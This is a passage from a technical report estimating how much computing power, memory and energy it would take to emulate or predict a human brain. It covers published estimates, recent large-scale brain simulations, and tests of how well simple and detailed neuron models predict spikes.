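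Deep networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells give much higher figures than Moravec's. In a shorter summary of his work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith estimates that they would use 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether the measure is mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up to the whole brain by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the deep networks.

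The scaling factor alone adds a thousandfold uncertainty. The retina is also unrepresentative, because it is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his mechanistic estimate is too low. The networks may do far more arithmetic than the retina's job requires, because their designers were trying to predict cells accurately and had little reason to limit computation.

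Comparing the visual cortex with an image-recognition network gives lower estimates. The network EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching them would take about 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. If the network did everything the visual cortex does, scaling up by neuron count would give 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

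But the image classifier does only part of the visual cortex's job. The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, and the image classifiers of 2020 made mistakes that people do not. This method gives 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain only if we assume that the visual cortex does 1,000 to 10,000 times as much work as the classifier. Nobody knows how to measure that ratio. Carlsmith treats the comparison only as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

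### The limit set by the brain's energy supply

The limit method uses physics to find a maximum. A bit is a choice between two states, such as 0 and 1. Erasing it forces both possibilities into one state, and the lost uncertainty has to go into the surroundings as heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for this:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

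20 / (3.0 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg published a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second in 2016. He used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, the value the formula gives with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. Correcting the error lowers the limit by a little more than half.

Converting the bound to FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Adding two eight-bit numbers and keeping only the eight-bit result erases about eight bits. If each of the brain's operations erased that many, the brain could perform at most about 8 × 10^20 of them per second. Operations that erase nothing have no Landauer minimum, so a brain that computed reversibly could in principle exceed this limit, though there is no good evidence that neurons work this way.

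Carlsmith cites an estimate by Laughlin and colleagues that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times as much energy on information as thermodynamics requires. Dividing the bound by those factors gives roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, which is close to the mechanistic range. The agreement is encouraging, but the result is in bits, not FLOP, and both calculations depend on a similar picture of how neurons carry information.

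The limit method has a more serious gap when the goal is emulation, because Landauer's principle limits how much information the brain can erase, but not how much work a digital computer must do to reproduce the brain's physics. The roadmap's level 10 needs 10^43 FLOP/s to track the molecules in the same 20-watt brain, and this doesn't violate the principle. The method is therefore evidence that matching the brain's abilities should not take more than about 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s, but it provides almost no evidence about how much computation a molecular emulation would need. Carlsmith does not consider the method conclusive even for abilities, although several of the experts he consulted were quite confident in such arguments.

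He also mentions an estimate by AI Impacts, which he did not vet. AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain moves signals between neurons and assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a handful of existing computers. That gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

### What Carlsmith concluded, and who disagreed

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%. These probabilities are his judgments after weighing the methods together, not calculated from a formula.

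Several of the experts thought the brain might need considerably more computing. Stephen Larson works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet Larson said in his interview that no model captured even half of its nervous system's behaviour. He doubted that very simple neuron models would be adequate, and he warned that their successes may be a biased sample, since the unexplained phenomena may be the ones that simple models can't handle. Carlsmith answers that a shortage of computing doesn't seem to be holding the worm project back. That is a fair reply about the worm, but it doesn't settle how complex a successful model will have to be.

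Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist who builds detailed neuron models, said many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and persist by custom. He also considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness of its synapses in complicated ways. Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by the argument based on dendritic branching, and he doubted that even the usual multi-compartment models capture everything a neuron does. Eric Jonas had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a single neuron can store.

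Konrad Kording raised the possibility that the brain learns by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. The brain has far more ion channels than synapses, so learning would require much more computing if it scaled with the number of channels. But Kording also favoured estimates in which learning roughly doubles the computing.

Anthony Zador, by contrast, thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, would be adequate. Carlsmith suspects most computational neuroscientists who have formed a view would accept models simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley, but he admits his choice of experts may have favoured lower numbers.

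These disagreements stem from a difference over where the burden of proof lies. Some experts start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail, while others start with the full biology and ask for evidence that a given detail can be left out. Because the evidence is so thin, the starting point largely determines the answer. Planning around the most conservative estimate, as Larson does, makes sense for someone building a computer that must not turn out too small. But it is a poor way to find the most probable value, and it would lead a superintelligence with limited computing to use some of it on detail that it may not need.

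### Two scenarios from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues share the roadmap's aim of reproducing a brain's internal dynamics, but they consider two scenarios with different levels of detail. Their simplified lower bound uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose responses rise and then fade. Their moderately complex scenario divides each neuron into five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, which is probably enough to capture some of what dendrites do. Its synapses also have short-term plasticity: they weaken as they use up their resources and recover when inactive.

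They count operations as Skocik and Long did and assume 16-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the arithmetic used in most scientific computing. They find that running a human brain in real time would take a very large cluster of processors, but one within reach of the biggest AI systems. Their example is Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, which has a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 FLOP/s at that precision.

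Most of this cost comes from the synapses. A clock-driven simulation typically updates every synapse each 0.1 milliseconds, so 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^18 to 10^19 updates per second, and each update takes at least one operation. The neurons need less, even in the more complex scenario. At Izhikevich's count of 1,200 FLOP per millisecond for each compartment,

86 × 10^9 neurons × 5 compartments × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

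According to Zanichelli and colleagues, making the synapses event-driven reduces the total by several orders of magnitude, even if the Hodgkin-Huxley neurons still update at every step. The minimum for the complex scenario is then roughly the 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s needed for the neurons. This is only five times the top of Carlsmith's range, and the factor of five is the number of compartments. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two estimates therefore disappears when both treat idle synapses the same way.

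Both scenarios omit neuromodulators and glia. They also omit long-term plasticity, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. That might matter little in a model that runs for the few minutes before someone makes a decision, but a model of a person over weeks of negotiation would need to form them. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that the more complex scenario is not an upper bound, since a neuron might need hundreds of compartments. A neuron with 500 compartments would need 100 times as much computing as one with five.

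They also leave out the computation needed to fit the model to data before running it, because it varies too much between projects to estimate reliably. This matters for predicting a particular person, because neurons and synapses with typical values would give a generic brain, and adjusting them to match an individual could take many trial runs. The operation counts also exclude delays from memory and communication between chips.

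### The older estimates

Most early estimates were based on either the retina or a count of synapses. The best known are by Moravec, by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, and by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Carlsmith reviews all three.

| Author and year | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up to the brain | 10^14 |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 synapses × 10 impulses per second | 10^16 |
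| Merkle, 1989 | Energy needed to send a spike a given distance | 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Retina, scaled up to the brain | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 connections × 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain regions for hearing, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Upper bound for simulating a personality | 10^19 |

The operations in this table are not all FLOP. Some are calculations of an unspecified kind, and others are events at synapses that might each take several FLOP. The estimates based on counting synapses also all assume that emulating one spike at a synapse takes a small, fixed amount of computing. If that assumption is wrong, all of these estimates are wrong, so their agreement adds little confidence.

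Kurzweil's last figure is the most relevant to predicting particular people. He allowed 1,000 calculations for each event at a synapse to cover complicated interactions in the dendrites, so his estimate for simulating a personality was hundreds of times higher than his 1999 estimate for the brain. A higher estimate seems right, since a person's character could depend on details that don't affect general ability. But the factor of 1,000 was a guess about dendrites, and he had no measurement of how much detail a personality requires.

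### Sorting the disagreements

Some of the differences come from researchers' different aims and would remain even if neuroscience were complete. A system that only has to match the brain's abilities can use better methods than the brain's. Carlsmith thinks the reasons to expect a figure below his range are stronger than the reasons to expect one above it. One reason for a lower figure is that evolution worked under tight limits on space and energy and could never redesign the brain from scratch, so a designer might do the same tasks with less computing. A better design helps much less with predicting a person, because the prediction has to include the mistakes and habits that the design would remove. Another reason he gives is that many neurons may be redundant, which could reduce the computing needed for either purpose.

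Other differences are about quantities that better measurements could settle. Estimates of the number of synapses vary tenfold. Assumed firing rates vary a thousandfold, from Carlsmith's lowest value of 0.1 spikes per second to the 100 that several older estimates used. Bostrom assumed 100 in a 1998 paper and arrived at 10^17 operations per second. With Carlsmith's rates, the same calculation would give 10^14 to 10^15. Event-driven updating can change an estimate as much as the firing rate can, but using it is a programming decision that requires no new facts about the brain.

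The widest disagreements are about which biological details matter. A threshold unit of the kind used in AI needs about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the deep network that copies a detailed model of a cortical cell needs about 2 × 10^10, a difference of more than eight orders of magnitude. Estimates that treat proteins or microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells) as computing elements reach about 10^21 operations per second for the whole brain. Resolving these disagreements would take experiments that compare models of different complexity on the same cells or the same behaviour, not more accurate counts of neurons and synapses. The details needed could differ between a model that only has to perform a task and one that has to predict a particular person's behaviour.

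## What have the largest brain simulations cost to run?

Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but they treat each neuron as a simple point. The fastest one with a published speed took about a minute of supercomputer time to simulate each second of brain activity. These runs help check estimates in FLOP/s because a real machine also has to store the synapses, find them in memory and pass spikes between processors.

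### Human-sized networks of point neurons

In 2013 the record was a network of 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, run with the NEST simulator on Japan's K computer. RIKEN (2013), the institute that hosted the machine, reported that 82,944 processors took 40 minutes to simulate one second. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a later run on the same computer with 6.04 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses. That run took 322 seconds per simulated second, about an eighth of the earlier time, with more than twice as many synapses. Better software probably explains much of the speedup, but the second network was also easier to simulate because its connections depended on distance, so more spikes could stay on nearby processors.

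The Digital Brain, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, was the first network to combine a full human count of neurons with data from a real person's brain. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations in parallel. They scanned a member of their team, divided his brain into about 24,000 cubes called voxels, and used the scans to set the number of neurons in each voxel and the odds of a connection between voxels. They also fitted the model to recordings of his brain activity.

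Simulating one second took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second and 118.8 seconds at 30. Quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the time. A straight line through the three timings implies that a simulated second would take 45 to 50 seconds even if no neuron fired. At the lower rates common in human recordings, the simulation would still run about 50 times slower than a brain, even though event-driven updating should greatly reduce the computing needed when neurons fire rarely.

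The Digital Brain leaves out learning and the delay between a spike and its arrival, and it has only four kinds of synapse. Its cortical neurons have about 1,000 inputs each, while real ones can have 10,000. (The stated averages for each region add up to 24 trillion synapses, half the published total, so the total may count each connection twice.) The model uses one-millisecond steps. Compared with a run using far shorter steps, its voltages were off by about 5% over a single second, and the errors tended to grow in longer runs.

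The largest run so far is *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026), which simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. It used 18,432 of the machine's nodes (linked computers) and sustained 24.44 PFLOP/s, or 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds. The paper does not give how many seconds of brain activity this covered, so the simulation's speed relative to a living brain is unknown.

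CerebroSim's synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues think the biological evidence is too limited to set the rules of learning across a whole brain. The program draws the strength and delay of each synapse at random. Scans determine only the number of neurons in each of about 20,000 voxels and the odds of connection between voxels. That is at most 400 million connection odds for 100 trillion synapses, or one for every 250,000 synapses. CerebroSim therefore has the size and rough layout of a human brain but no one's memories or skills, which depend on particular synapses being strong or weak. The Digital Brain has the same limitation even though it was fitted to one man's scans, because the synapse strengths of all neurons of one type in a voxel come from the same distribution.

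Researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany and their partners are working towards a run that would store every synapse individually. They have adapted NEST to GPUs and plan to use JUPITER, Jülich's exascale supercomputer (capable of 10^18 FLOP/s). In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues project that JUPITER could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The team was still preparing the run in March 2026.

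Their largest actual simulations ran on 1,024 GPUs of an Italian machine and had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. To study bigger networks, they had four GPUs each build its share of the network as if the rest of the network existed. This tests whether a network would fit in memory, but it can't measure speed because the GPUs send no spikes. The closest evidence on speed is their model of 32 areas of macaque visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses, which ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. A brain-sized network would need far more communication between GPUs.

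### A mouse cortex with detailed neurons

The largest run with detailed neurons covers a much smaller brain. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 connected regions, built from the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and wiring. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire, a technology news site, that each neuron has hundreds of compartments and that simulating one second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds.

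Feng and colleagues quote an estimated speed of 7.31 PFLOP/s for this simulation. If that was the speed during the 32-second run, simulating one second of mouse cortex took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. With the same number of operations per neuron, simulating the human cortex's 16 billion neurons in real time would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and more if their larger dendrites need more compartments.

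That is close to the roadmap's corrected figure of 10^21 FLOP/s for level 5, but partly by coincidence. The mouse model has hundreds of compartments per neuron rather than the 10,000 the roadmap assumed, so each compartment needs perhaps 30 to 130 times as much arithmetic as the roadmap assumed. One likely reason is that real neurons have many more kinds of ion channel than the Hodgkin-Huxley model does.

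Almost all of this arithmetic goes into the neurons, since 26 billion synapses receiving a few spikes a second handle only about 10^11 deliveries a second. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary on the Digital Brain, Wang and Aimone (2024) speculated that adding learning and dendrites would eventually make neurons need more computation than synapses. The mouse run suggests that adding dendrites is enough to do this, even without learning.

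The mouse model has no plasticity or neuromodulators and represents sensory input only crudely. Arkhipov warned that a simulation can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong. He also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku at this level of detail. But it would run very slowly. Each node would hold about 600 times as many neurons as in the mouse run, so if run time grew in proportion, one simulated second would take more than five hours.

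| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEST, 2013 | K computer, 82,944 processors | 1.73 billion points | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| Later K computer run | 63,504 nodes | 6.04 billion points | 24.5 trillion | 322 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion points | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual areas, NEST | 32 GPUs | 4.13 million points | 24.2 billion | 15 |
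| Mouse cortex | Fugaku, about 150,000 nodes | 9 million, with hundreds of compartments each | 26 billion | 32 |
| CerebroSim | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion points | 100 trillion | Unknown |

### Why CerebroSim used about 1% of its machine

Each LineShine node has a theoretical peak of 120.6 TFLOP/s, or 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the 18,432 nodes together could reach 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 1.1% of that. Feng and colleagues also report efficiencies of 91% and 94%, which measure how well the program keeps its speed per node as it runs on more nodes, not how much of the peak speed it reaches.

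Other large simulations also used little of their hardware's capacity. The mouse cortex simulation ran at less than 2% of the rated speed of its Fugaku nodes. Wang and Aimone estimate the Digital Brain's computing power at roughly a tenth of an exascale machine's, or 10^17 FLOP/s. In the 65 seconds it took to simulate one second, that hardware could have done 6.5 × 10^18 operations. Delivering the spikes and updating the neurons should take less than 5 × 10^15 operations, even at 50 for each neuron update. By that count, useful arithmetic used less than a thousandth of the machine's capacity.

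Part of the problem is that spikes make very small messages. When a neuron fires, the program has to notify every process (a separately running part of the program) that holds one of the neuron's targets. In CerebroSim, a process sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of about 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so messages this small would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. The traffic is also irregular, because some regions fire much more than others and nobody can schedule the spikes in advance.

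Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by bundling messages heading the same way. They also made use of the brain's signal delays. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to reach its target, so the program can send it whenever the network is free, as long as it arrives in time. Together these changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication routines.

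The other problem is fetching synapses from memory, which takes far longer than the single addition in each delivery. The fast memory in a LineShine node can move about 8 terabytes a second. If each synapse takes up 12 bytes, four each for its target, strength and delay, the memory can supply at most 670 billion synapses a second. One addition for each comes to 0.67 TFLOP/s, or about 0.6% of the node's peak. Updating the neurons takes more arithmetic per byte, which may be why the measured figure is somewhat higher.

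Memory probably slows CerebroSim more than messages between nodes do, at least now that the program bundles them. On only 144 nodes, it ran at 0.21 PFLOP/s, or 1.2% of their peak. Using 128 times as many nodes lowered that share only slightly, so most of the shortfall from peak must occur even on a small machine.

The gap between how fast chips can do arithmetic and how fast they can move data has been growing for decades, and engineers call it the memory wall. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak FLOP/s have risen about threefold every two years, while the speed of memory has risen 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates compound to increases of 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links.

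Memory capacity has also fallen behind computing speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 41 TFLOP/s in 2004. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis that found memory speed and delays between chips to be key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it tested, including the more detailed compartment models.

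Forecasts of brain simulation based on FLOP/s are therefore probably too optimistic. At these rates, a tenfold improvement takes about four years for arithmetic, ten for memory speed and fourteen for the speed of links between chips. But the gap between peak and achieved speed depends on chip design, and a superintelligence that wanted to run many brain models could build hardware that keeps memory next to the processors.

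### Regenerating synapses from a random seed

The whole-brain version of CerebroSim needs at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Together, those nodes have 2.65 petabytes of memory, or about 27 bytes per synapse. Knight and Nowotny (2020) proposed a way to avoid storing most of this data in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*. Their method uses a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random but is the same every time for a given seed.

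When a neuron fires, the program works out a seed from the neuron's identity and uses the random number generator to produce the list of its synapses, with their targets, strengths and delays. It then delivers the spike and deletes the list. The next time the neuron fires, the program produces the same list, so the network behaves as if the synapses had been stored in memory. This saves scarce memory by doing more arithmetic, for which these machines have spare capacity. Feng and colleagues tested a version of this method on 144 nodes, with a model covering less than 1% of the brain's regions. A more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%, with almost no effect on running time.

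A simulation can regenerate its synapses from a short seed, instead of storing them, only because those synapses were random. A particular person's synapses reflect their genes, their development and everything they have learned, and no short seed will reproduce them. A 64-bit seed can generate about 10^19 different networks. If each of 10^14 synapses could only be strong or weak, the number of possible networks would have 30 trillion digits, so the chance that one of the generator's networks matches a given person's is effectively zero. A seed long enough to specify that person's network would be about as long as the full list of synapses.

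Learning causes a further problem, because once a synapse has changed, the original seed gives the wrong strength. Simulating a real person might still take less memory than storing every synapse in full. A program could compress regularities in the brain's wiring, and a model built to answer one question might store only the synapses that affect the answer and fill in the rest at random, though nobody knows how many it would have to store. Without such reductions, at CerebroSim's 27 bytes per synapse, simulating a person with 10^14 synapses would take about 2.7 petabytes, which would fit in El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory, while 10^15 synapses would take about 27 petabytes, five times what El Capitan has.

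### Energy per synaptic event

Energy use is easier to compare across machines if we measure it per synaptic event, meaning the delivery of one spike to one target neuron. In October 2026, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues reported one of the lowest figures so far, 13.16 nanojoules, in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. They simulated a standard test network that represents one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. The simulation ran on four Graphcore chips, which give every processing core its own fast memory, and was 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this network.

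They measured 11,362 joules over 15 minutes of simulated activity. The neurons fired about 223 million times in total, and each spike went to 3,880 targets on average, so

11,362 J / (2.23 × 10^8 × 3,880) ≈ 1.3 × 10^-8 J per event.

A human brain with 10^14 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, has 10^14 events per second. At the same energy per event, simulating it in real time would take

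10^14 events per second × 13.16 × 10^-9 J ≈ 1.3 × 10^6 watts,

or 1.3 megawatts, roughly 66,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Even the small test network used 12.6 joules per simulated second, more than half of what an entire brain uses.

The real figure for a whole brain would probably be higher, because the test network was small enough to fit entirely in the chips' own memory. A brain with 10^14 synapses would need about 1.3 million such chips at the same density, and most spikes would travel much further. Even at a small scale, spreading the same network over eight chips instead of four cut the speed from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. The measurement also covers only the chips, not their host computers or cooling.

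More conventional hardware uses more energy on the same test. Schöfmann and colleagues list 74 nanojoules per event for a GPU and 480 for NEST on ordinary processors, which would come to 7.4 and 48 megawatts for the whole brain. The number of events is also uncertain. Assuming 10^15 synapses and four spikes per second, even the Graphcore figure gives 53 megawatts.

These figures are still far below older ones. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate that simulating the human cortex in real time on conventional supercomputers would take about 10 gigawatts. The Allen Institute suggested in May 2026 that emulating a human brain would take roughly an entire data centre.

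Electricity would be a minor expense for short predictions. At 1.3 megawatts, simulating the minute before someone makes a decision would use about 22 kilowatt-hours, or roughly two dollars' worth at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. It would cost more to build a machine with over a million chips and obtain the data to make the model match that person.

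## Do more detailed models predict neural activity better?

Extra biological detail justifies the extra computation only if it makes predictions more accurate. Most of the evidence on this comes from single neurons. Small additions to a simple point neuron model clearly improve predictions of when real cells fire. The evidence that modeling a cell's full shape and all its ion channels helps is much weaker, partly because few researchers have run a fair comparison.

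### Measuring predictive gain

The predictive gain of a more detailed model is how much more accurately it predicts held-out data, the recordings that the modellers did not use to fit it. Held-out data are necessary because a model with many adjustable numbers can match one recording closely and still fail on the next. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types* (Gouwens, Berg and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem in detailed models of 170 neurons from mouse visual cortex. The team adjusted the density of each kind of ion channel until the model's response to one steady current resembled the real cell's. Many early versions matched that response well but stopped firing under a stronger current, although the real cells kept firing. The team had to add a penalty for this failure to their fitting procedure.

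Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because a neuron that receives the same input twice does not fire at exactly the same moments both times. The noise ceiling is the best score that any model could reach given this variation. Researchers estimate it by repeating an input and checking how well one response predicts another. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, build the ceiling into their score:

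score = variance in the recorded spikes explained by the model ÷ variance explained by a repeat recording

If two recordings of the same neuron explain 80% of the variance in each other and the model explains 60%, the model scores 75%. The score also depends on how precisely the model has to time each spike. Teeter and colleagues used windows of 10 milliseconds, and a wider window would allow larger timing errors.

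Another common score counts matching spikes and subtracts the matches that would happen by luck. *A stimulus-dependent spike threshold is an optimal neural coder* gives the formula for this coincidence factor:

Γ = (N_coin − E[N_coin]) / (½ (N_data + N_model) × (1 − 2νΔ))

N_coin is the number of recorded spikes that have a model spike within Δ seconds, and E[N_coin] is the number expected by chance. N_data and N_model are the total numbers of recorded and model spikes, and ν is the model's firing rate. A perfect model scores 1, and random firing at the same rate scores 0 on average. Suppose a neuron and its model each fire 100 times in ten seconds, and 70 of the spikes match to within 4 milliseconds. Random firing would produce about 8 matches, so Γ is 62/92, or 0.67.

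### The spike-prediction competitions

In 2007, neuroscientists began holding competitions to predict the spikes of real neurons. According to *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition*, the best entries in the first two years were integrate-and-fire models with one extra variable, such as a threshold that changes over time.

*How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) describes a larger competition, held in 2009, with four challenges and 33 entries. For the first two challenges, experimenters injected a fluctuating current into a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory cell type of the cortex) and into an interneuron, a cell that acts on its neighbours. Entrants received the first 38 seconds of each recording and had to predict the spikes in the next 22. The winner was an integrate-and-fire model whose threshold rises after each spike and then falls back, which makes the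 model less likely to fire again immediately. It correctly predicted 59.6% of the pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6% of the interneuron's.

The best entry in the third challenge was again a threshold model, with two extra equations for a dendrite. This challenge should have suited detailed models better, because the experimenters injected current into both the cell body and a dendrite 600 to 700 micrometres away, so that spikes starting in the two places could interact. The last challenge used a neuron in a living animal's visual pathway. Given the neuron's input from the eye, a threshold model predicted 90.5% of its spikes, 11% better than the earlier published analysis of the same data.

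Gerstner and Naud conclude that threshold models with adaptation can predict all the predictable spikes in tasks like these. If so, the 40% of the pyramidal cell's spikes that the winner missed were noise, but their article gives no noise ceiling for that cell. Nobody entered a detailed model, and Gerstner and Naud suggest that such models may have been too hard to tune. The competition therefore shows that simple models do well, but not how much a well-tuned detailed model would add.

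A threshold model cannot predict some effects at all, such as how a neuron responds to a change in temperature or to a drug that blocks certain ion channels, because it doesn't represent the channels that the heat or the drug acts on. This might not matter for a superintelligence predicting someone's ordinary decisions. It would matter more if the person had a fever or had just started taking a sedative, although a model could approximately correct for such effects without representing every channel.

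The competition also showed that modellers have to tune the parameters for each neuron separately, even among cells of the same type. A model of a particular person's brain would need the same tuning for billions of cells.

### Point neurons and compartment models on the same kind of data

The Allen Institute in Seattle has published both point-neuron and compartment models of cells from mouse visual cortex. Teeter and colleagues built five versions of the point-neuron model, which they call generalised leaky integrate-and-fire (GLIF) models, for up to 645 cells. They fitted each version to responses to one set of fluctuating currents and tested it on another set with the same statistics. They also quote scores for the institute's compartment models.

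| Model | What it includes | Cells | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIF 1 | Plain leaky integrate-and-fire | 645 | 70.2% |
| GLIF 2 | Adds a realistic reset, and a threshold that jumps after each spike | 254 | 67.7% |
| GLIF 3 | Plain model plus currents that linger after each spike | 645 | 72.4% |
| GLIF 4 | Combines the additions in GLIF 2 and GLIF 3 | 254 | 75.9% |
| GLIF 5 | Adds a threshold that also adapts to the voltage | 253 | 77.6% |
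| Compartment model | Passive dendrites | 195 | 65.1% |
| Compartment model | Active dendrites, with their own ion channels | 107 | 69.3% |

The best point neuron closes about a quarter of the gap between the plain model and the noise ceiling. It has five variables instead of one, so it should need at most several times as much computing per neuron. The comparison is a little loose because the more complex versions needed an extra test that only some cells received. The benefit varied between cell types. The median score rose from 74.7% to 84.1% for inhibitory neurons and from 68.0% to 74.8% for excitatory neurons. For one class of fast-firing inhibitory cells, the plain model already scored 93.1%, which left little room for improvement.

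Adding detail did not always improve predictions. GLIF 2 reproduced the voltage between spikes better than GLIF 1, but it predicted the spikes less accurately. Teeter and colleagues measured its reset rule from recordings that also reflected the lingering currents, and the rule improved predictions only when the model included those currents. Modeling one process more accurately can therefore make the output less accurate if the model leaves out another process that normally offsets it. The same could happen in a brain model that adds biological mechanisms one at a time.

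The compartment models scored slightly lower than the simplest point neuron, but part of the difference must come from how the models were fitted, so it is not good evidence that the extra detail is useless. Gouwens and colleagues fitted their compartment models to as many as twelve features of the response to a steady current, such as spike height and the delay before the first spike. Teeter and colleagues adjusted each point neuron's threshold to reproduce the timing of spikes, which is what the test measured.

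The test also favored point neurons, because all the current entered at the cell body. In a living brain, most input arrives at thousands of synapses spread over the dendrites, and a compartment model should have an advantage with that kind of input. Teeter and colleagues acknowledge that their tests leave out complex processing in dendrites. A fair comparison would deliver realistic input to the dendrites of a real cell and fit both kinds of model to its spikes.

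Teeter and colleagues note that repeated attempts to fit a compartment model to the same cell can produce very different sets of ion-channel densities that match the data about equally well. Any of these sets may be good enough for predicting spikes, but an emulation at the level of ion channels needs the cell's actual densities, and recordings of its voltage may not be enough to identify them.

### How hard is it to copy a detailed neuron?

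Controlling thousands of synapses on a living cell is difficult, so several groups have studied dendrites using a detailed computer model in place of the real neuron. They train a second model, which takes less compute to run, to predict the detailed model's output from its input. If only a complicated second model can do this, the detailed model must be computing something complicated.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London first used an artificial network to copy an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A single hidden unit was enough. They then tried to copy a compartment model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with active dendrites and a realistic mix of synapses. Ordinary fully connected networks did not fit it well, but the seven-layer network that Carlsmith discussed did. That network has 128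 channels per layer and detects patterns across the synapses and over the recent past.

Most of the difficulty came from the voltage-dependent NMDA receptors. Active synapses raise the voltage nearby, so the effect of one input depends on where the others arrive. The current through these receptors also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the neuron combines inputs over that time.

The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variance in the detailed model's voltage. For spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.991. This is the probability that the network rates a spike as more likely in a random millisecond when the cell fired than in a random millisecond when it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. A high AUC can be misleading because spikes are rare. If a cell fires once a second, a network that wrongly predicts a spike in only 1% of the empty milliseconds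 produces about ten false spikes for every real one.

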